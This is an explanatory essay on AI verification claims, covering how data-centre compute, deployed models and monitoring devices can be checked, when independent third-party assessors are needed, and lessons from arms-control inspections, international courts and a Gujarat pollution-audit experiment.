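# Independent Experts for Checking AI Verification Claims: Why They Are Needed, How They Are Assembled and What Their Findings Are Worth

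## What an AI verification claim is and who can check it

AI verification is the checking of statements about AI systems, the computers that run them and the organisations that build them. For example, a developer may state that it tested a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, or a government may state that its data centres keep to the limits of an agreement. Regulators, customers or a rival government may have reasons to doubt such a statement and want evidence beyond the speaker's word. A statement that someone else wants to check is a *verification claim*. Checking one takes technical skill and access to secrets, which the party making the claim has and the doubter often lacks. This is why there is interest in independent experts who are competent to check the claim and whom both sides would believe.

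Writers define verification differently. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, uses the word for any process by which states assess each other's compliance with an agreement. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief on the most capable general-purpose models, applies it to a wide range of claims about how developers train, test and run their systems, so its definition covers companies as well as states. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, distinguishes verification from monitoring, which gives a regulator a report of what happened. Verification gives the regulator grounds to believe that report. For example, a company's own logs may be complete and accurate, but they can't reassure someone who suspects that the company edited them.

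The *prover* is the party whose claim is in doubt, and the *verifier* is the party that wants to know whether the claim is true. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) takes both terms from computer security. A *third-party assessor* is a separate party that checks the claim. Nuclear arms control has been verified both with and without a third party. The United States and the Soviet Union checked each other directly, so each was both prover and verifier, while the International Atomic Energy Agency checks states on behalf of its members. Baker and colleagues would call the agency a verifier too, but a separate term is useful because a rival that wants an answer and an outsider that supplies one have different interests in what the answer is.

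### One data centre, four claims

Suppose the operator of a large data centre declares that it serves only approved models. Serving a model means running it for users, which engineers call inference, and a model is approved once it has passed an agreed set of safety tests. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives a very similar example, the claim that the model running on certain hardware is a specific one that has passed certain tests. Amodo, which wrote it, is an engineering firm that builds verification equipment, so it has an interest in the demand. Harack and colleagues list a similar rule for treaties.

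The declaration is a single sentence, but an outsider has to believe four separate things before believing it.

| Claim | How it could be false | Skill that a check needs |
|---|---|---|
| The declared chips are the only ones | The operator has more racks in an unlisted hall or another building | Site inspection, knowledge of data-centre equipment and chip supply chains |
| The declared work is all that ran on them | The operator ran an unapproved model and left it out of the records | Network engineering, cryptography, accounting for computing time |
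| The model in use is the one that passed the tests | The operator swapped or retrained the model after the tests | Machine learning, close knowledge of inference software |
| The monitoring equipment is sound | Someone hid a weakness in it, or a way to spy | Chip design, hardware security, practice in attacking devices |

Few people have all of these skills, so a credible check of even this one sentence probably takes a team.

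Inspectors can establish which AI chips are in a given building. Harack and colleagues point to nuclear arms control, where states have long inspected and monitored buildings, equipment and staff. They expect similar methods to work for AI chips, such as comparing a building with its plans, watching its entrances and fitting equipment so that tampering leaves a trace. Chips outside inspected buildings are harder to locate. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) includes a method that measures how long a chip takes to reply to a trusted server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most 150 kilometres from the server.

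A claim that includes the word "only" is hard to verify, because an operator can show a visitor a chip but cannot easily show that no other chips exist. Harack and colleagues describe this as an asymmetric burden of proof, and inspectors have partial answers to it. They start from what the prover declares, which gives them something definite to test, and they search separately for omissions. Computing power is also finite, so the more of a country's known chips inspectors can tie to declared work, the less capacity remains for hidden work, though secret chip production would undermine this calculation.

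Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that sits on every data line between the data centre and the outside world. For each piece of traffic it computes a hash, a short string that changes if the data change and that nobody can feasibly turn back into the data. The verifier keeps the hashes and the operator keeps the data. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator must produce the matching data inside a secure facility, where other machines rerun the computation. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *k* records, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With one false record in a thousand, 3,200 checks give a 96 per cent chance, however much traffic the centre handles. The device is meant to stop the results of an unapproved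 model from leaving the building unseen, but it does not stop the operator from running one.

A customer who sends a question to a cloud service cannot tell which model answered. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) note that a full cryptographic proof can take hundreds of seconds per question for models with billions of parameters. They propose instead that the operator commit to a record of the whole computation and then reveal a few randomly chosen entries.

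A verifier can also check a claim by rerunning the computation. The same model often gives slightly different numbers on the same input, so a cheat used to be able to blame a mismatch on normal variation. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that modern inference software gives identical results, down to the last bit, if the verifier knows certain details of the set-up. This makes the excuse much weaker, so a mismatch counts as evidence against the claim.

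Chips can also sign a statement of which software they are running, a feature called attestation. *Beyond Training* rates this kind of proof for individual answers as near-term and estimates that providers could comply with a mandate in two to three years, but its survey found that the main commercial inference services did not yet offer it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more cautious and holds that attestation on AI chips still needs research before a regulator or treaty body could rely on it. The two ratings are compatible, because a feature good enough to sell to customers may still fail against a state determined to defeat it.

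### Compliance claims and tool claims

The claims about chips, work and models are *compliance claims*, which concern whether the operator is keeping to the rule. The claim about the monitoring equipment is a *tool claim*. It has two parts because the verifier fears that the operator can fool the device, while the operator fears that the device spies on it. Cankaya and colleagues turn both fears into design requirements. The operator must be unable to hide significant amounts of information in the traffic, and the verifier must be unable to extract the operator's proprietary information.

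Doubt about either half is enough to make the arrangement fail. The 96 per cent in the hashing scheme holds only if the hashes cover all the traffic on the line. If the operator can slip data past the device, the remaining records may all be true, but the verifier can learn nothing from 3,200 correct answers about the traffic that escaped. If the operator suspects the device of spying, it will refuse to install it, and the verifier will get no evidence. Even a flawless device does not help when the operator has a second, undeclared data centre.

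Baker and colleagues generalise this point by dividing compliance into four parts: the prover describes its declared computing truthfully, the declared computing obeys the rules, the known chips do no undeclared work, and no hidden collections of chips exist. A prover that means to cheat will choose the part the verifier checks worst, so the chance of catching it is roughly the chance of detection on that part. If a regime has a 95 per cent chance of detecting cheating on three parts and a 10 per cent chance on the fourth, it has about a 10 per cent chance of catching a careful cheat. This rule of thumb ignores a prover that commits small violations in several places at once. A compromised tool can weaken the checks on several parts together, which is a reason to examine tools first.

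The hardware is hard to examine. According to Harack and colleagues, a leading chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and no known method can image them all without destroying the chip. Nobody can prove that two such chips are identical either, so a clean sample does not show that the rest of the batch is clean. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that a chip maker colluding with a spy agency could produce attestations that pass every test of validity. Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid the problem with a device that contains no processor both sides must trust. It splits the light in the optical fibre so that the operator sees everything the verifier receives. Someone still has to inspect the splitters, wiring and code, and attack them as a cheat would, before either side has reason to rely on them.

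### The transparency-security trade-off

The fear of spying extends to human inspectors as well as devices. Showing enough to prove compliance can reveal secrets that a rival could use, which arms-control scholars call the *transparency-security trade-off*. Harack and colleagues give three examples. Inspectors who count nuclear weapons at a military base also learn about the base's weak points. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors in Iraq because he feared they would expose his security apparatus to foreign attack. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol, partly because effective inspection would require access to the civilian biotechnology industry and its trade secrets.

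The simplest way to prove which model is running in a data centre is to hand over its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. But anyone who holds the weights can run the model, so the proof would give away what the operator most wants to protect. A list of chip locations would help the verifier count the chips, but an army that depends on them would worry that an enemy could use the list to choose targets. A power meter that samples a chip a thousand times a second can also leak data from the model running on it. Aggregated readings do not carry the same risk, and they still allow a fair estimate of how much computing took place.

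The trade-off is worst when the information is very sensitive and the check exposes much that is unrelated to the rule. It shrinks when the verifier's intelligence services already know what an inspection would show. A check that revealed only a yes or no would avoid the trade-off. One attempt to get close to that is confidential computing, a set of chip features that let agreed code run on data neither party can read. Another is an assessor who sees the secrets and passes on only the finding.

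### A company before the public, a state before a rival

Suppose first that a company owns the data centre and a regulator, acting for the public, wants to know whether the declaration is true. The natural assessor is an auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which covers third-party assessment of the leading AI companies, makes the auditor's independence from the company a core principle. The regulator may have legal powers to demand access and punish lies, and the secrets at risk are mainly commercial. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that the European Union, the United States and China have all adopted measures under which oversight bodies conduct audits and developers report on themselves. It adds that self-reporting does not replace outside checks.

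When the prover is a state and the verifier is its rival, no court has authority over both, the secrets may be military, and the prover can use an intelligence service to try to defeat the check. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification* assumes a prover that exploits every gap and complies only when detection is likely. An audit that satisfies the prover's own regulator may not convince the rival, which may believe the auditor works for the state. Baker and colleagues observe that even after a violation is proven, the rival must still work out whether a company acted alone or with its government's backing.

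Harack and colleagues distinguish direct verification, in which the rival or an international body does the checking itself, from indirect verification, in which it relies on an intermediary such as the prover's domestic regulator. They expect verifiers to prefer direct verification because it yields better information, and provers to prefer indirect verification because it keeps outsiders away from their secrets.

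The UN Scientific Advisory Board finds hardware attractive when the parties cannot agree on an auditor. But it accepts in the same brief that several countries would have to audit the hardware and software before anyone could be confident that they contain no backdoor, a hidden weakness that lets someone get around the protections. The parties would therefore still have to agree on trusted experts, who would examine the device instead of the data centre.

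### The evidence, and what exists today

The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists four sources of evidence. In a human audit, people with access to an organisation examine whether its claims are true. Software records show what a system did, and cryptography can make them hard to falsify. Hardware devices, inside the chips or attached to cables and power supplies, measure or certify what the machines are doing. Staff testimony comes from whistleblowers, and Baker and colleagues also include interviews. They consider testimony the most readily available source because it needs no new technology, but its strength depends on how many people a violation involves and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues also add national intelligence work, which a rival can do without permission but which third parties find hard to confirm.

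No treaty-level system for verifying AI is in operation as of early December 2026. The United States and China agreed in September to a dialogue that was to meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) described a channel for handling AI-related incidents. In late November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions, but Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work. A dialogue and an incident channel let the governments exchange statements but give neither a way to check them.

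The technology is not ready either. Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could do so after about five years of serious effort. The UN Scientific Advisory Board collected estimates of what hardware-based checks between states would take, and these ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Small pilots are under way. Amodo is building a system that reruns declared work from a single rack of NVIDIA chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks in a research cluster. A government-funded red team, a group of experts who attack a system with permission, controls the test plan there and publishes the results, including the failures.

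## Why the assessor should be neither the checked party nor its rival

The argument for third-party assessors has four premises:

1. A party's report about itself carries little weight when a false report would pay.
2. Assessors who work for a rival may spy, may accuse falsely, or may tell the truth and find that nobody believes them.
3. Competent people exist who belong to neither camp.
4. Both sides would accept these people's word.

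If all four hold, an outsider is the right person to check the claim. Each fails in some real cases, and those cases help show when rivals can manage without an outsider.

### What a party's own report is worth

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* when it can affect the speaker and the listener only by changing what the listener believes. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, applies the idea to international disputes. A state that is ready to fight will say so because the threat may win it a concession. A state that is bluffing will say the same thing for the same reason, so the listener cannot use the message to tell them apart. A declaration that a data centre runs only approved models has the same defect, because an honest operator and a cheat would both make it.

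Iraq is an extreme case of a checked party whose main statement was true but persuaded hardly anyone who doubted it. Until the summer of 1995 its government lied by denying that it had ever had an offensive biological weapons programme. In December 2002 it gave the United Nations a declaration of about 12,000 pages, which stated that it had no banned weapons left. The US government dismissed the declaration and invaded three months later. The American-led Iraq Survey Group then searched the country, found no stockpiles, and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its old chemical weapons in 1991.

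Self-reports are sometimes useful. Kydd notes that people can believe cheap talk when both parties want the same thing, such as to meet at the same place, or when the speaker doesn't care what the listener does, as when a stranger asks the time. A report is also more credible when lying is riskier. A company that faces fines, and whose staff may talk to the regulator, risks more with a false report than a government that controls its own courts. The UN Scientific Advisory Board expects advanced on-chip checks to take some years to build and suggests starting with self-reports and cryptographic records.

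### What goes wrong when a rival does the checking

The Security Council set up the United Nations Special Commission, UNSCOM, in April 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Its achievements included the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions. UNSCOM was formally a third party, but it had few staff of its own. Governments lent it most of its inspectors and went on paying them, and many of the best-qualified people came from the armed forces, weapons laboratories and intelligence services of the United States and its allies.

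Iraq hid material and moved it ahead of inspections, so UNSCOM needed intelligence to find it. From 1996 some of its inspectors carried equipment to record the radio traffic of units they suspected of hiding weapons. Those units also guarded Saddam Hussein, so a recording that helped inspectors find missile parts could also help a foreign government find him. In early 1999 American newspapers reported, citing US officials, that US intelligence had used the inspection system to listen to Iraqi military communications for its own purposes, partly through equipment that UNSCOM's leaders did not know about.

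UNSCOM had already withdrawn its inspectors in December 1998, just before American and British aircraft bombed Iraq for four days, and Iraq never let them back. For years Iraqi officials had called the inspectors spies, often as an excuse for obstruction. The newspaper reports showed that the charge was partly true, and UNSCOM lost what support it still had among the Security Council members who wanted a new body. Its history supports the premise about rivals and also shows that a rival's agents can work inside a body that is formally a third party.

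In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission, UNMOVIC. The new inspectors were UN employees. The UN paid them from an account it controlled, funded by Iraqi oil revenue, so neither Iraq nor the governments that had lent staff to UNSCOM could use salaries to influence them. Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat who led UNMOVIC, accepted tips from national intelligence agencies but would not give them information in return. Recruits took courses on Iraqi culture as well as on weapons. But UNMOVIC lost some of UNSCOM's most experienced people in the change, and critics feared that Iraq would find the new teams easier to fool.

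From November 2002 to March 2003, UNMOVIC inspectors in Iraq tested many of the accusations that rival governments had made. They visited sites that intelligence agencies had named and found no weapons of mass destruction at any of them. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which handled the nuclear side, established that documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries. UNMOVIC also ruled against Iraq when it found that one type of missile exceeded the permitted range, and Iraq began to destroy those missiles under supervision. Many of the American and British officials who accused Iraq probably believed what they said. A rival's assessor who expects guilt can make a false accusation without lying, by treating every gap in the evidence as a sign of guilt.

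A rival's friend can also fail to persuade even when telling the truth. In 1982, after Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig tried to mediate between Argentina and Britain. Kydd recounts how Haig sent an envoy to tell General Galtieri, the head of the Argentine government, that Britain would fight. Galtieri replied that it would not. The warning was accurate, but Haig sympathised with the British and would have had reason to give it even if he had thought they were bluffing.

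### Whether competent outsiders exist

AI expertise is concentrated in the places an assessor would have to check. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary, estimates that probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research. Many of them work for the leading developers, or used to. Kydd argues that good go-betweens are rare more generally, because people who know a side well have usually spent years with it and tend to come to share its views. Haig could judge British intentions because he had long dealt with British officials, but that history also made him useless to Argentina.

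One answer is to recruit citizens of other countries. How far this helps depends on how much nationality affects judgement. The best measurements come from international courts, where votes are public and a judge's own state is sometimes a party. *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?* (Posner and de Figueiredo, 2005) examined the votes of judges on the UN's court for disputes between states. Judges voted for their home state about 90 per cent of the time, whereas the average party gets half the votes, since each vote goes to one of two sides. The sample was modest, because the court had decided only dozens of cases since 1946.

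Part of that gap could arise because states with a judge on the bench happened to have better cases. Posner and de Figueiredo also found strong evidence that judges favour states about as rich as their own. This result is harder to explain away, and it matters more for choosing assessors because it shows that a judge can lean towards one side without being its citizen. Dyevre (2025), in *Decision Making on the World Court*, reached a similar view by using the court's split votes up to January 2023 to place judges on a scale, with those who often vote together close to each other. The judges divide along much the same lines as their home states do in the UN General Assembly.

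Evidence from the European Court of Human Rights is more encouraging. Voeten (2008), in *The Impartiality of International Judges*, analysed a new dataset of dissents there and found no sign that judges systematically follow cultural or geopolitical loyalties. The study did find some evidence that judges with insecure careers were more inclined to favour their own government. Changing the terms of appointment can reduce that kind of bias. At the time of the study, judges served six-year terms and needed their government to nominate them again if they wanted to be re-elected. Since 2010 they have served a single nine-year term, so they have less reason to please their governments.

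An engineer who reports that a record doesn't match its hash has less room for bias than a judge who interprets a treaty. But an assessor also decides where to look, how many oddities to pursue, and whether a gap in the logs is an accident or a violation, and bias can affect each of these decisions. The International Court of Justice deals with national bias by balancing it. If only one party has a judge of its nationality on the bench, the other may appoint one for that case. The two national judges' votes will often cancel out, leaving the decision to the other judges. A panel on an AI dispute could likewise have one expert from each rival and a majority from elsewhere. Given the findings on wealth and voting blocs, the rivals would have to consider more than nationality when choosing that majority.

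### Whether both sides would accept the answer

UNMOVIC had UN staff of many nationalities, its own payroll and a cautious leader, Hans Blix. In early 2003 Blix told the Security Council that the remaining work would take months, but the United States invaded in March anyway. Staffing rules can't guarantee that findings will be accepted, because acceptance depends partly on what the listener has already decided to do.

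A government can also stop accepting a whole institution. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body heard appeals in trade disputes between states, and governments fought over who should sit on it. *Are WTO rulings biased?* (Pauwelyn and Pelc, 2025) interprets these fights as a sign that governments know an adjudicator's nationality may matter. The United States complained that the body had exceeded its powers, a different charge from national bias, and blocked new appointments. Since December 2019 the body has had too few members to hear an appeal.

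So the premise that both sides would accept an outsider's word is the weakest of the four. Rivals can strengthen it by agreeing on the experts, the methods and the consequences before anyone knows the result. Either side could still reject the finding, but doing so would be more embarrassing.

### Rivals that inspected each other

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries verified it without a third party. Scher and colleagues cite it and the later START treaties on long-range weapons as agreements that the parties verified themselves. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed almost 2,700 missiles as each other's inspectors watched. Each country also had a yearly quota of short-notice visits. For 13 years American inspectors lived outside a missile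 factory at Votkinsk, west of the Urals, and Soviet and then Russian inspectors lived outside one at Magna, Utah.

Each side had to assume that some of the visitors worked for the other's intelligence service, the danger described in the premise about rivals. Several features limited that danger. The treaty set out what inspectors could see, and escorts stayed with them. Both countries received visitors, so a government that harassed the other's inspectors could expect the same treatment for its own. Missiles are large and easy to count, and under a total ban a single one is proof of a violation. Each government also had to satisfy only itself and its own legislature, so the inspections didn't have to produce findings that both sides would call fair.

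The lack of an umpire mattered after the inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of having tested a banned cruise missile, and Russia denied it and made accusations of its own. No independent body could examine the missile and report. The dispute went on until the United States left the treaty in August 2019.

Like the two Cold War powers, the United States and China both have people who could carry out the checks, in this case on AI. But a skilled visitor to a data centre may come away with ideas worth copying, whereas an inspector can count missiles without learning how to build a better one. The country that is ahead in AI therefore has more to lose from an exchange of visits.

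### Why a biased messenger can be easier to believe

Kydd challenges the assumption that a neutral person is the most credible one. The argument uses a game-theoretic model in which two parties bargain over something worth 1 and a mediator may give advice. Kydd illustrates the model with a numerical example.

- **The dispute.** Player 1 holds 0.6 of the prize and is content. Player 2 holds 0.4 and may prefer to fight. In a fight player 1 wins with probability 0.4 and pays a cost of 0.3.
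- **The secret.** Only player 2 knows its own cost of fighting, which is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 0.4. If the cost is below 0.2, player 2 would rather fight than live with the status quo. The chance of this is one half.
- **The offer.** Player 1 proposes a division, and player 2 accepts it or fights. A generous offer makes war less likely but wastes part of the prize if player 2 would have backed down anyway. Without advice, player 1 does best by proposing to keep 0.45.
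- **The advice.** The mediator receives a hint about whether player 2 is weak (high cost) or resolute (low cost), and the hint is right 60 per cent of the time. The mediator can pass it on or lie. If player 1 believes the mediator, it proposes to keep 0.50 on hearing "weak" and about 0.42 on hearing "resolute".

If the hint is that player 2 is weak and the mediator reports it honestly, player 1 offers less, and Kydd's formulas give a 20 per cent chance of war. If the mediator lies and calls player 2 resolute, the chance falls to about 3 per cent. A neutral mediator who only wants to prevent war will therefore lie. The mediator would also say "resolute" when that was the true hint, so player 1 always hears "resolute" and learns nothing.

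Kydd measures bias by the weight that the mediator gives to player 1's share. A weight of 0 means neutrality, and a weight of 1 means that the mediator values the share as much as player 1 does. A mediator who favours player 1 gains when player 1 concedes less, which can make honesty about a weak opponent worth the added risk of war. If war lowers the mediator's payoff by 0.3, the weight must be at least 0.78 for this to hold. Above 1.38, the mediator will call a resolute opponent weak so that player 1 doesn't concede. Only a mediator between those limits is believable both when calling the opponent weak and when calling it resolute.

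Kydd's example of success is the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin, who went to Belgrade in June 1999, during NATO's bombing campaign over Kosovo. Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milosevic, accepted NATO's terms after Russian officials told him to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously. Russia leaned towards Serbia, so its warning was credible. But Kydd also cites a contrary account, in which Russia no longer sided with Milosevic and the invasion threat mattered little. In a statistical study by Patrick Regan, which Kydd cites as well, neutral interventions were associated with longer conflicts than biased ones were. This result fits the model, although intervention covers much more than passing on information.

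The same problem arises in verification. An assessor who wants a treaty to survive is tempted to report compliance, because a reported violation may end the treaty. The verifier knows this and discounts every report of compliance from that assessor. It would more readily believe such a report from an expert who shares its suspicions and would have been glad to find a violation by the prover.

Kydd's model leaves room for credible neutral experts, because both limits on useful bias are proportional to the mediator's cost of war. If that cost falls by half, the minimum weight drops from 0.78 to 0.39. If it falls to zero, a neutral mediator has no reason to lie. Mediators in the model lie because they want to keep the peace. An inspector whose job and reputation don't depend on the treaty's survival is therefore easier to believe than a diplomat who negotiated it, which is a good reason to keep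 the two roles separate.

Kydd also says that the model covers only information about resolve, which the listener cannot check at the time, but technical findings often come with evidence. If an assessor claims that a record is false, the verifier's own staff can rerun the computation, so the assessor's sympathies matter much less. Those sympathies matter fully when the finding rests on secrets that the assessor saw and must not pass on. An assessor also needs its own access to the machines. A mediator whose only sources are the parties adds nothing, because each side will bluff to it just as it would to its opponent.

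### Hardware as a substitute

If rivals can't agree on a person, they might agree on a device, which is the main appeal of hardware for the UN Scientific Advisory Board. The board also sees a practical advantage in devices, because they can monitor AI uses that are growing in scale and number without the auditor having to add staff at the same rate.

The board describes options that differ widely in strength. Confidential computing is already available in the newest chips, but it probably won't stop every attack a state could mount. Engineers could fit existing machines with tamper-detecting meters for power and data traffic, which would show how hard the chips are working and how much they communicate, but not what they are computing. Future chips might attest to almost any property of a computation, perhaps even against a state with physical access to them. The board also mentions neutral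 data centres, which the parties would build and guard together for their most sensitive work.

The monitoring device still needs an audit, but that job is narrower than auditing data centres. Examiners study one design, which need not contain any operator's secrets. Each side can use its own experts for this, or even build its own duplicate device. With such hardware, the rivals' own engineers can therefore do some of the work that third parties would otherwise do, because mutual inspection of the device is comparatively safe.

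### Two national inspectorates beside a joint body

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt progress towards AI that is substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. Their draft treaty combines mutual inspection with a common organisation. An Executive Council governs the organisation by consensus, with the United States and China as its only members at first. A Coalition Technical Body keeps the register of large chip clusters, maintains the list of permitted training methods and proposes changes to the limits. Either country can veto the technical body's decisions.

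The two governments also do their own checking. Under the draft, any training run above 10²² operations, about a week's work for 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically present. Either side may refuse. Both countries also interview researchers and place auditors inside high-risk organisations, and the technical body gives them information about declared training runs to verify independently. Scher and colleagues argue that these "parallel efforts" give each country the assurance it needs with as little loss of autonomy as possible.

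Requiring two approvals makes a violation less likely to go unnoticed. If each inspector independently notices 80 per cent of violations, at least one of them notices 96 per cent. False alarms also increase. If each wrongly objects to 10 per cent of legitimate runs, 19 per cent of those runs face an objection. The gain in detection is smaller at an American site if the American inspector has little wish to find anything, because the Chinese inspector is then the only real check, as under the INF Treaty.

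A developer in another country, such as France or India, would need permission from the United States and China, whose companies compete with it. The technical body is the closest thing to a third party in the scheme, and it could not overrule either government. The draft is designed to satisfy those two governments and does less for everyone else.

### When a third party is necessary

Mutual inspection can replace a third party when both rivals have the skills to inspect, each has about as much to lose from the other's visits, and each needs to convince only itself. Counting chips in declared American and Chinese data centres comes close to meeting these conditions. So does examining a monitoring device, since both sides can take samples apart in their own laboratories.

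A third party is useful when mutual inspection works but the inspectors may disagree about what they have found. Suppose a Chinese team says that a batch of records is missing and the American operator blames a failed disk. An outside expert can examine the disk and give both governments a way to settle the matter without either backing down. An outsider can also maintain the common rules and registers. The rivals could still run the regime without this help, but small disputes would be more likely to grow.

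A third party is needed when the verifier can't do the check itself or when the prover can't safely let it. Most governments can't do the check themselves. A country with no AI industry may have a great deal at stake in an agreement between the United States and China, but it has no team that could inspect their data centres, and any assurance from either power comes from an interested party. In other cases, the evidence consists of model weights or military work, which neither rival will show the other. A third party then has to examine the evidence if no device can check the claim without exposing it.

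An outside assessor may also be needed to convince other states. A government that is satisfied a violation occurred may still need them to join in sanctions, and they have no reason to take an accuser's word. The United States was in this position over Iraq in 2003, when the outside inspectors did not confirm its case and the Security Council never voted to authorise the invasion.

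## Independence from the party being checked

An assessor can stand outside both camps on paper and still rely on the prover for money, access or a next job. Independence means freedom from the prover's money, appointment, career rewards and editing. Nobody can observe an assessor's motives directly, but outsiders can read contracts, accounts and employment histories, which answer five questions:

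- Who selects the assessor?
- Who pays, and how much of the assessor's income comes from that payer?
- Who may edit, delay or block the report?
- Who decides whether the assessor gets more work?
- Where did the staff work before, and where might they work next?

An assessor can do well on some of these and badly on others. A charity that takes no money from a developer still needs the developer's permission to test its next model, and *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that this may discourage assessors from publishing unwelcome findings. A developer's control over edits is also usually a matter of degree. It has good reason to review a report for factual errors and trade secrets, but that review may also let it soften a conclusion.

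### The Gujarat experiment

The most direct evidence on selection and payment comes from a two-year experiment on factories in the western Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's environmental regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996 the state had required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases.

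Under the scheme, audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for filing false reports. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while an honest audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Duflo and colleagues infer that auditors often skipped measurements and made up the numbers.

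The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. Half of them, chosen at random, worked under new rules in 2009 and 2010.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The plant chose its auditor | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The plant paid a price it had negotiated | A common fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat measurements | None that auditors knew of | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of readings, unannounced |
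| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year the fee ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well readings matched the repeats |

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat measurements at a sample of plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare reported with actual pollution in both groups. Under the old rules, auditors reported 93 per cent of plants as within the limit for airborne particles, including 73 per cent at between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit. The repeat measurements showed 59 per cent of plants over the limit and only 19 per cent in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

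The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 80 per cent, to about 5 per cent of readings. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. The improvement therefore came from the terms of the work rather than from more honest auditors. Some false reporting remained, since 39 per cent of particle reports still fell just inside the limit, compared with 14 per cent of repeat measurements.

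Plants responded to the more honest reports by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at the others. The fall was mainly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This pattern fits the record of the regulator, which threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10 per cent where pollution was under one and a half times the limit. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules widened the gap. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings reduces the difference to 0.11 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

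The researchers introduced the reforms as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the reforms depend on one another. Auditors could simply pocket a higher fee if nobody repeated their measurements. Repeat measurements would do little if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in clients. And assigned auditors would still cut corners if the fee didn't cover the work. Some separate evidence supports the accuracy bonus. When it began, reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations. But the bonus started at the same time for every plant in that group, so something else may have caused the jump.

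### What carries over to AI

Payment from a common fund is the easiest arrangement to carry over to AI. In American nuclear power, for example, plant operators pay fees to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which employs the inspectors stationed at each plant and decides where they work. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists possible sources of money, including insurers, a regulator's fund, an industry levy and business customers in high-risk sectors, but recommends none of them yet because the evidence is thin.

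Random assignment is harder for frontier AI because there are few assessors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and most of the plants were textile factories. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that the specialised bodies assessing frontier AI have only a few hundred full-time staff between them, and each tends to cover one field, such as biological risk or deception by models. A random draw could therefore send the wrong specialists. Assessors also need time to learn how a developer works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where this initial effort is large. An outside body could instead choose a qualified assessor and appoint it for a single long term, as judges at the European Court of Human Rights have served since 2010. The developer could not dismiss the assessor, and the assessor would not have to worry about reappointment.

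A small market also makes assessors dependent on each client. A common benchmark in other industries is that a client threatens an auditor's independence once it supplies 10 or 15 per cent of the auditor's fees. An assessor with six equal clients and no other business gets almost 17 per cent from each. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that AI may need a higher threshold, and notes that assessors with other lines of work could more easily stay below one. A common fund would avoid the problem because no developer would pay its assessor directly.

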